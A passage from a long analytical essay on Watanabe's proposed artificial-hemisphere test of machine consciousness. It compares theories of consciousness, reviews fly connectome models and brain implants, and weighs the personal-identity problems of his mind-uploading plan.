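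But local loops don't explain why the person sees one room. Two visual areas could each host experience without those experiences belonging together, so a supporter of the theory would also need to explain what unites them. Watanabe's 2011 finding that awareness has little effect on V1 also fits poorly with versions in which the loop must include V1. Loops among later visual areas would avoid that conflict.

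Some researchers think that consciousness depends on biology. Anil Seth has argued that it may be tied to how living things regulate and maintain themselves. If so, a machine that copied the signals of a right hemisphere but had no metabolism would host no conscious stream. Either the biological hemisphere would be doing all the seeing, or the subject would be mistaken about seeing the left half of the visual field.

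Lab-grown neural tissue might change some of these theorists' minds, and Schneider's too. Koch told Carroll that in 20 or 30 years researchers may be able to grow sheets of neural tissue as large as a human cortex, about a foot across and two or three millimetres thick. Koch thinks such a sheet might experience vast empty space. Someone who thought consciousness required a living body as well as living cells would still doubt that the sheet experienced anything.

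### Agreement about every observation

Suppose the subject looks at the mark and reports one continuous room, with the cup on the left. The cup disappears when the machine is off, the biological hemisphere has developed no new map, and the subject can compare objects on the two sides. Supporters of all these theories could accept these observations and still disagree about where the experience is.

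| Theory | Simulated on ordinary processors | Same network in brain-like hardware | What decides the number of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Only the biological hemisphere hosts a stream | The machine may host one, alone or as part of the whole | Which systems have the highest Φ |
| Global workspace | The machine is a supplier or part of the workspace, depending on how it broadcasts | The same | How many workspaces there are |
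| Recurrent processing | The machine may host local experience | The machine may host local experience | The theory needs an added account of unity |
| Biological | Only the biological hemisphere hosts a stream | Only the biological hemisphere hosts a stream, unless the hardware is alive in the right way | How the living parts are organised |

Watanabe wants the test to help scientists choose between theories, but its main result means different things under different theories. A workspace theorist can take a positive report to mean that a visual processor was successfully connected, while Koch can explain it as a simulation that sends useful data. Watanabe would need the constraint to persuade either of them, but both already have reasons to reject it, since neither thinks that an intact brain contains two joined streams.

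Direct tests of theories of consciousness have not settled the matter. Koch described to Carroll a collaboration in which supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory agreed in advance on predictions that would count against them. Koch's side, integrated information theory, expected the activity most closely linked to experience at the back of the cortex, while global workspace supporters expected it mainly at the front. At a meeting in May 2023, the participants agreed that neither theory had been completely right, but supporters of both carried on with their theories.

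Koch also helped start a company that makes a device for detecting consciousness in unresponsive patients. The device sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures the complexity of the electrical response on a scale from 0 to 1. People who are awake or dreaming typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, while people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia score below a threshold of about 0.31. Experimenters could try something similar on the joined subject by sending a pulse into the biological hemisphere and recording how the disturbance spread through the machine.

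A complex response from both sides would show that they were working together. Such a response wouldn't convince Koch that a machine running on ordinary processors was conscious, because a simulated network could produce the same complex pattern without the physical integration he requires. A biological theorist would object that researchers set the threshold using human brains. The measurement would be most useful for a hemisphere of living tissue, where the result would mean the same thing as in a patient under more of the theories.

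### When nobody can count the streams

So far, the number of streams has been one or two. Schwitzgebel suggests in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that a conscious machine might not have a definite number. He imagines systems whose parts can access different but overlapping regions of a workspace. For example, a robot's movement and speech systems might share some information but not all of it.

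He gives the example of someone on a wet park bench who sees trees, feels damp and remembers when the trees were smaller. Normally all three are parts of a single experience. In a partly unified mind, the sight could be experienced together with the damp, and the damp with the memory, but not the sight with the memory.

Suppose a table in Watanabe's test room extends across the midline, and there is a cup on the left and a lamp on the right. Call the experience of the cup C, the experience of the table's edge in the middle T, and the experience of the lamp L. Suppose also that C and T belong together, and so do T and L, but C and L do not. If any chain of connections is enough to make a single stream, there is one stream, because T connects C to L. If every experience in a stream must belong with every other, there are two, C with T and T with L. Both answers are reasonable because the two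 groups overlap, so the number of streams may depend on how we choose to count them.

Philosophers often object that nobody can imagine what such a mind would be like. Cochrane cites the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter's reply that nobody can imagine having two separate streams from the inside either, yet many people accept that split-brain patients have them. It is harder to say what would distinguish a shared T from two matching copies of it. Cochrane's answer for the Hogan twins also applies here. If experimenters could change the table's edge for one side without changing it for the other, there would be two copies. This test is clear in principle, but no existing technique can alter the experience itself while leaving everything around it alone.

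Partial unity would make a positive report harder to interpret. The subject might call the room continuous because the table runs smoothly across the middle, even if the cup and the lamp were never together in one experience. If the subject could compare the cup with the lamp, that would show only that information about both had been combined, which can happen without a single experience of both. Schwitzgebel also suspects that introspection and memory may impose a unity that the original experience lacked, which could distort the subject's report.

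There may also be no definite answer to whether the machine is conscious. Schwitzgebel compares consciousness with baldness, which has borderline cases because it depends on many small facts. A broadcast that reached half of the available processes might be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. In that case, there could be no yes-or-no answer to whether the machine's stream has joined the subject's, even for someone who knew every physical detail.

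Koch's theory excludes this, because a system either has the highest Φ or doesn't. Schwitzgebel regards such sharp boundaries as a reason to doubt the theory. But some sharp boundaries in nature are real, and any of them could seem as strange as one extra fibre merging two minds. Critics need a reason to think that consciousness has borderline cases, like baldness and unlike the presence of an electric charge. The strongest reason is that the brain processes associated with consciousness seem to come in degrees.

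### How much delay one stream can tolerate

Time may also limit how far a stream can extend. If experiences belong together only when their host systems can influence each other quickly, a slow link could prevent unity even if it carried plenty of information. Dominus reports an account from the Hogan twins' neurosurgeon that implies a delay of milliseconds between one girl seeing an object and the other seeing it. A delay that short might have little effect on unity.

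Suppose that a signal must cross the link and a reply must return within a time T. If the distance is d, the signal's speed is v and the machine takes a time c to compute its reply, the condition is:

2d/v + c ≤ T

A signal travelling at 10 metres per second takes 12 milliseconds each way along a 12-centimetre fibre. If T were 100 milliseconds, an invented figure, the machine would have 76 milliseconds to respond. Two people on opposite sides of the Earth would fail the same condition even with a perfect cable, but would pass if T were 300 milliseconds. Light in glass needs about 100 milliseconds to cover the 20,000 kilometres between them each way.

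The theories give different reasons for choosing T. Lamme's loops form within the visual system in a fraction of a second, and a broadcast through the workspace usually takes longer, so a workspace theorist might accept a slower link. In integrated information theory, the relevant timescale is the one at which the system has the most causal power over itself. A link too slow to matter at that timescale would add nothing to Φ there. None of the theories yet gives a precise limit for a brain joined to a machine.

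Watanabe's engineers could add delay to the interface a few milliseconds at a time and ask the subject when the room stops looking whole. A ball moving left to right at 20 degrees of visual angle per second covers one degree in 50 milliseconds. If the machine's signals arrived 50 milliseconds late, the left-hand picture of the ball would lag by that one degree, about half the width of a thumb at arm's length, and the subject might see a break or a double image at the midline. The brain might also learn to correct for the lag, as it does for other timing differences between the senses. A visible break would show that the machine's signals were late, but a delayed camera feed would produce the same break.

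## Carrying out the test and extending it to mind uploading

Watanabe's test needs an artificial hemisphere and an interface, and nobody has built either. He has described how he would make both, and in 2025 his group published early work on the artificial hemisphere, using the brain of a fruit fly.

### From a dead brain to a trained network

In the plan Watanabe described to Research Features, a team would start by cutting a dead person's brain into very thin slices, imaging each slice with a scanning electron microscope, and tracing the nerve fibres from one slice to the next. This would produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

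A connectome shows which neurons are in contact but not how strongly they affect each other. Watanabe would add realistic simulations of the different types of neuron and set the connection strengths through training. He expects the finished network to have a "neutral" consciousness, roughly a standard human mind without anyone's memories. It may not be neutral, though, because brains probably store memories partly in their connections, and the donor's wiring could carry traces of those memories into the machine.

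The network would also have to use spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send along their axons. Most artificial networks represent a neuron's activity as a single number, roughly its average firing rate. MinD in a Device planned to build the generative model as ordinary AI and later convert it into a spiking network. The company considered the conversion essential for connecting the machine to a brain, because living axons carry spikes.

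### What the fruit-fly networks can do

Biologists have already mapped the fruit fly's brain. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) used the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways to build a model network. The properties of individual neurons weren't known, so they were estimated by training the network to work out how an image was moving. The trained network then predicted the activity of real neurons.

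Watanabe's group trained its networks on visual input alone, since nobody tells a fly which way an image is moving. In *Connectome-Constrained Unsupervised Learning Reveals Emergent Visual Representations in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, Toyoda, Nishiura and colleagues (2025) modelled the fly's right optic lobe, which processes vision, with about 45,000 neurons and more than 4.5 million connections. Video entered through the light-sensitive cells, and the network learned to rebuild it accurately from the signals that came back to those cells.

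The real wiring seemed to help a similar network in Kai, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), *Estimating the Synaptic Efficacies of the Drosophila Optical Lobe Full Connectome*. The network learned its task well when it started from the connectome, while one that started from random weights learned poorly. But random weights can be hard to train for reasons unrelated to the fly's wiring. A better comparison would keep the real weights and shuffle which neurons they connect.

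The group also checked for a property it had not trained the networks to have. Flies have motion-detecting cells called T4, which respond to moving bright edges, and T5, which respond to moving dark edges. Each type has four subtypes, whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. In *Unsupervised Future-Predictive Learning in the Connectome-Constrained Drosophila Optical Lobe*, Nishiura, Toyoda and Watanabe (2025) trained a network to predict the image 60 milliseconds ahead. Its T4 and T5 cells separated bright edges from dark ones, but their preferred directions were not spaced 90 degrees apart. In a related model from the same three researchers, *Training the Drosophila Connectome as an Autoencoder*, the T4 cells became selective for direction, but their preferred directions again did not quite match those in real flies.

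These results are encouraging for the plan of combining measured wiring with training, because some lifelike behaviour appeared without anyone specifying it. They also show how errors could go unnoticed. The group could tell that the preferred directions were wrong because biologists had measured them in flies. With a human hemisphere, the group would often have no such measurements and might mistake an error for a harmless difference between people.

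The fly networks are still far from what Watanabe wants. The neurons in Nishiura's prediction model have smoothly varying voltages and don't produce spikes. When Toyoda's team showed its network an unchanging picture, the activity of many neurons settled down. But Watanabe expects consciousness to emerge when a network behaves like a mammal's brain, with all its complex noise. Koch counts about 8 billion cortical neurons in one human hemisphere, roughly 180,000 times as many neurons as Toyoda's network has. Nobody has a way to find out whether a simulated optic lobe experiences anything, since a fly could not serve as the subject in Watanabe's test.

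### Why the electrodes would go between the hemispheres

Most implants that stimulate the cortex have electrodes in or on the grey matter. Watanabe rejects this placement because of an experiment in *Direct activation of sparse, distributed populations of cortical neurons by electrical microstimulation* (Histed, Bonin and Reid, 2009), which used optical imaging to see which neurons responded to current from an electrode.

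Even the weakest currents activated scattered neurons, some of them far from the tip. Many researchers had assumed that a weak current would activate a small ball of neurons around the tip and a stronger one a bigger ball. When the team moved the tip by a hundredth of a millimetre, less than the width of a neuron, about the same number of neurons responded, but they were entirely different ones. The current was probably exciting axons passing the tip. In Harvard Medical School's *Scientists Get First Close Look at Stimulated Brain*, Histed compared the tissue to a box of unwound yo-yos, where a pencil pushed into the box touches a few strings that lead to yo-yos all over it.

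Later work in awake monkeys also found widespread effects. In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates* (2023), Yun, Mishler and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex through one electrode at a time and recorded spikes from neurons across the whole array. Inhibition usually followed, lasting up to 150 milliseconds. Engineers can shape the pulses to favour cell bodies over axons, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

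Watanabe proposes targeting the axons. If each cut fibre in the corpus callosum grew onto its own electrode, a current there would activate one known fibre instead of whichever fibres passed nearby. He told Research Features that this is probably the only plausible way for a brain to communicate adequately with a device. He may be right about an artificial hemisphere, but the general claim is too strong, because electrodes in the grey matter already let blind people recognise letters.

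One difficulty with the design is that when a surgeon cuts an axon, the part still attached to the cell body can survive, but the part beyond the cut dies. A living left hemisphere would therefore keep the fibres it uses to send signals to the right hemisphere but lose the ends of the fibres that used to bring signals in. The machine could receive signals from the left hemisphere through the surviving fibres, but it would have no natural route for sending signals back.

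An electrode can make a pulse travel backwards along an outgoing fibre to its cell body, and the signal could then spread through the cell's local branches. But it would reach different synapses from those natural callosal signals reach. This matters because Watanabe argued in Berkeley that the test is valid if the interface mimics the natural connections between hemispheres. Living neurons in the array's coating might solve this by growing new fibres into the hemisphere, but the coating he describes is only a surface for cut axons to attach to. Adult brain axons also regrow poorly, so even the half of the interface that records signals would be a major achievement.

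### How current implants compare

The closest existing device to Watanabe's array is probably BISC, which also combines its electrodes and electronics on a single silicon chip. The chip is flexible, 12 millimetres square and less than a twentieth of a millimetre thick. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025) reports recordings for up to two weeks in pigs and two months in monkeys. According to Columbia Engineering's *Silicon Chips on the Brain* (2025), BISC can also stimulate through 16,384 channels, and has so far been used in people only in studies of short recordings during surgery.

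BISC can record from at most 1,024 of its electrodes at once, while the callosum has 200 million fibres, or almost 200,000 for each channel. The electrodes would also have to be packed more tightly. At BISC's spacing, 200 million of them would cover about 1,500 square centimetres, but the cut face of a corpus callosum is roughly 7 square centimetres. BISC also rests on the surface of the brain and picks up the combined activity of nearby neurons, whereas Watanabe needs to separate individual fibres.

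Heat is another limit. BISC's designers followed a guideline of at most half a milliwatt per square millimetre. On an array the size of the callosum, this would allow about 350 milliwatts per face, or less than 2 billionths of a watt for each fibre. BISC uses up to about 60 millionths of a watt for each channel it records, more than 30,000 times that allowance.

Watanabe might not need every fibre. The patient BT did well with only a centimetre of callosum left, and much of what the hemispheres exchange is unrelated to sight. But even if a visual link needed just 1 per cent of the fibres, that would be 2 million, about 120 times the number of BISC's stimulation channels.

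Implants already in long-term human use have far fewer electrodes. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads (Fierce Biotech, *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*). People with severe paralysis use it to control computers (NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*). In November 2026, Neuralink announced that US regulators had approved a pivotal trial, the large study that usually comes before an application to sell a device (*Elon Musk anunță că implantul cerebral Neuralink este aproape de lansare*, 2026). The N1 reads signals from the brain, but an artificial hemisphere would also have to send signals back.

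*Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn, 2026) reports that most of the electrode arrays implanted in 14 people kept detecting their intended movements, for up to 7.3 years. The safety record is less clear. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that studies are small, sometimes count the same participants twice and rarely follow them for long enough. It also counts losing a function that someone has come to depend on as a harm. Watanabe's subject could lose half of the visual field if the device broke.

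### A smaller experiment on animals

The animal experiment that Watanabe proposed in Berkeley needs only an artificial link between two living hemispheres, not an artificial hemisphere. The animal would look at a mark while a shape appeared on each side, and indicate whether the shapes matched. On some trials the link would filter out the fluctuation and pass on only the average activity. He thought a limited link might be enough, which would make the experiment much easier.

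If a fibre fires ten times in half a second at irregular intervals, the filter could count the pulses and send ten evenly spaced ones to the other side. This would keep the average rate of 20 per second but lose the original timing.

If the animal failed only with the filter on, the fluctuation hypothesis could explain the failure, but so could the loss of ordinary information carried by the timing of pulses. For example, fibres that respond to different edges of one shape might fire together, and spacing the pulses evenly would hide this from the other hemisphere. The filter also has to wait half a second to determine how many pulses to send, so the animal might fail because the signals arrived late. To rule this out, the experimenters would need to delay the full link by the same amount.

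Experimenters could also combine the live average with fluctuation recorded on an earlier trial with the same shapes. If the animal could still match the shapes, it wouldn't need a disturbance spreading through both hemispheres at that moment, which would count against Watanabe's hypothesis. If only the live fluctuation worked, that would support the hypothesis, though the live signal might contain useful information that the recording lacked.

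Whether or not the hypothesis is correct, engineers could use the experiment to learn how good a link must be for two hemispheres to use each other's information. They could vary the number of working fibres or the delay and see when the animal stopped matching the shapes, although a match would not prove that the animal saw both shapes in one experience.

The experiment can't show that a machine is conscious. Watanabe chose two biological hemispheres because he assumes they contain consciousness, and the only artificial part is a relay between them. Even if the animal performed perfectly, that would give no reason to think the relay is conscious. It also wouldn't support extending the primary-primary constraint from brains to machines, because no machine replaces a hemisphere in the experiment.

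### Why language models can't take the test

A language model could not be used in this arrangement as it stands. It receives text in small pieces and calculates what is likely to come next. Many current models also accept images, but they process the whole picture rather than half of a scene while a partner processes the other half. They also have nothing like the fibres that a missing hemisphere would have used, so surgeons would not know what to connect.

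The subject would not know what to look for when connected to a language model, either. With an artificial right hemisphere, the left half of the room should appear, but there is no corresponding half of language to appear, because one hemisphere, usually the left, processes most language.

Engineers could show an image model only the left half of the room and train an adapter to convert the model's internal activity into pulses for the biological hemisphere. But if they kept adjusting the adapter until the subject saw the cup, it would in effect be a video feed, and a positive result would be little evidence about the model. If the subject saw nothing, the adapter could be the cause.

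Watanabe could take a less direct but more promising route by using artificial hemispheres to find a law of consciousness and then checking whether a language model satisfies it. If the law required a generative model in his sense, researchers would look for a process that simulates the outside world from the top down and corrects itself against incoming signals. People call language models generative because they produce text, but that doesn't show whether they have such a process. Researchers would also need reason to think that a law established with brain-like machines applies to very different ones. Until then, the test can't answer the direct question about AI, which Comșa considers intractable.

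### The uploading plan

Watanabe's plan for uploading a mind would use both living hemispheres and two artificial ones:

1. Engineers build two artificial hemispheres with neutral consciousness.
2. Surgeons cut the connections between the living hemispheres and insert the two-sided array. It links the living left hemisphere to an artificial right one, and the living right hemisphere to an artificial left one.
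3. The person's memories pass into the machines.
4. The living hemispheres die.
5. Engineers connect the artificial hemispheres to each other.

The second step would allow a form of the consciousness test without destroying a healthy hemisphere. But the living right hemisphere would still process the left half of the room, and it might pass hints to the left hemisphere through a movement or a sound. To rule this out, the experimenters could give the machine its own camera, pointed at a different scene. If the person's eyes faced an empty table while the camera faced a cup, a report of a cup could not have come from the living right hemisphere.

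Memories would transfer to the machine as the person recalled them, either naturally or through electrical stimulation. Watanabe expects the machine to recall each memory when the person does, because their consciousnesses have merged, and then to store it as a brain does. If the stimulation used electrodes in the grey matter, it would be subject to the same scattering that led him to put his interface elsewhere.

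Recalling every memory could take a very long time. Someone who recalled a different memory every minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 350,000 in a year, and would have no complete list to work from. Much of what makes a person distinctive, such as a sense of humour or a way of walking, isn't a memory they can recall. The machine might pick up habits from the everyday traffic across the link, but it would then be learning what the person was like rather than receiving what was stored in the brain.

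A successful transfer would not show that two streams had merged, because an unconscious network could learn from the signals that crossed the interface while the person was remembering. It might later describe the person's childhood home in convincing detail, as a language model trained on someone's diaries could.

### Is the continuity seamless?

Watanabe thinks his plan is better than scanning a dead brain and simulating it, because "you" would not live on in that simulation. He compares his plan to callosotomy, in which, by his account, the patient's one stream of consciousness becomes two, both continue from the original, and nobody dies. He describes the death of the biological hemispheres as a similar separation, after which consciousness continues in the machines.

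Unlike uploading, a callosotomy normally leaves both hemispheres alive. The primary-primary constraint implies that the living left hemisphere hosts a stream of its own even while it is linked to a machine, so that stream ends when the hemisphere dies. The machine's stream may continue, but it began in a neutral device and joined the person late in life. MinD in a Device compared the last stage to losing one hemisphere in a stroke, but the hemisphere that survives a stroke has always been part of the person.

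So the constraint Watanabe needs for the test makes uploading look less like moving into the machine and more like leaving one's memories to a close companion. Uploading would serve him better if the living hemisphere and the machine hosted a single stream that could shrink into the machine without ending, as the intact brain's stream might shrink after a hemispherectomy. But then the linked hemispheres would not be primary-primary.

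Some supporters of uploading don't think gradual methods have any advantage. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) compare gradually replacing a brain's neurons to scanning the brain, destroying it and building a replica. They also consider an intermediate case, instant replacement, in which artificial neurons spread through the brain, learn what each living neuron does and then all take over at once. This differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and from scan-and-copy mainly in where the new brain is. If neither speed nor location decides whether a person survives, then either all three methods preserve the person or none does.

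Watanabe could reply that his method, unlike scanning, includes a period when the person and the machine share experiences. That is a real difference if the streams do merge. Many small changes can also add up to a large one, so Wiley and Koene need more than a series of similar cases. But they assume that every method produces the same physical brain, and Watanabe's plan falls further short of that than an ideal scan would. The scan would copy the person's own wiring, whereas his machine would have a stranger's wiring and whatever memories had crossed the link.

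### Twins in place of one patient

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* assumes that the technology works and asks what happens to C, the patient who wants to be uploaded. The operation splits C's consciousness in two, and each half then merges with an artificial hemisphere. When the artificial hemispheres join, they form another conscious being, making three if the biological hemispheres are still alive.

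Watanabe's order differs slightly, because he would let the living hemispheres die before joining the machines. The table shows the number of separate subjects in each order, assuming that every hemisphere can be conscious without the others.

| Stage | Oxford's order | Watanabe's order |
|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 1 | 1 |
| After the cut | 2 | 2 |
| With a machine linked to each living hemisphere | 2 | 2 |
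| Next step | Machines join: 3 | Living hemispheres die: 2 |
| Last step | Living hemispheres die: 1 | Machines join: 1 |

Both orders end with one subject, but it doesn't follow that this subject is C. If the left and right halves were each strictly the same individual as C, they would be the same individual as each other. They can't be, because one could die while the other lived. The Oxford article compares this with an embryo that splits into identical twins. Neither twin is the original embryo, and it's hard to say whether the embryo has died.

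On the view that people are human organisms, C dies when his body dies of the illness, and the being in the machine is somebody new who thinks like him.

Watanabe can't easily avoid the objection by denying that the cut creates two subjects, since he took the idea for his test from split-brain patients with two streams of consciousness. If Pinto is right and these patients keep one consciousness, C might survive the cut undivided, but Watanabe would lose the model for his seamless transfer.

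C could instead replace one hemisphere at a time. Surgeons would remove the right hemisphere and connect an artificial one to the left. Later, when the left hemisphere died, a second artificial hemisphere would take its place. There would never be two people with a claim to be C, so the twinning objection would not apply. However, he would have to give up a healthy hemisphere at the start, and the last living stream would still end with the left hemisphere.

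### Whether it matters that C is gone

The Oxford article suggests that C may be asking the wrong question. He might instead care whether someone will continue his conscious life with his memories, preferences and ways of thinking. If the machine does, on some views he has what matters, even though no one afterwards is strictly C.

This idea owes a lot to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In a case that Wiley and Koene discuss, surgeons move a person's two brain hemispheres into separate bodies, and both survive. Parfit thought the important relation was psychological continuity, which he called Relation R: the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person at ten to the same person at eighty. Unlike strict identity, Relation R can hold between one person and two. If either hemisphere alone had survived, the patient would have counted as living on, so it would be strange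 to treat the survival of both as being as bad as death.

This is a good reply to the twinning objection for C, if his memories and character do transfer to the machine. He also needs the machine to be conscious. A machine that remembered his wedding but felt nothing would preserve his stories, but most people who want to be uploaded hope for more than that.

The reply is harder to accept for the living hemispheres. C agreed to the plan before the operation, when there was only one of him. By the time the living hemispheres are due to die, each has spent months or years with its own machine. One of them may have changed its mind, and the other's willingness to go ahead would be little comfort to it. The links would also have to stay in place until the hemispheres died, because otherwise the hemispheres would have new experiences that no machine had received.
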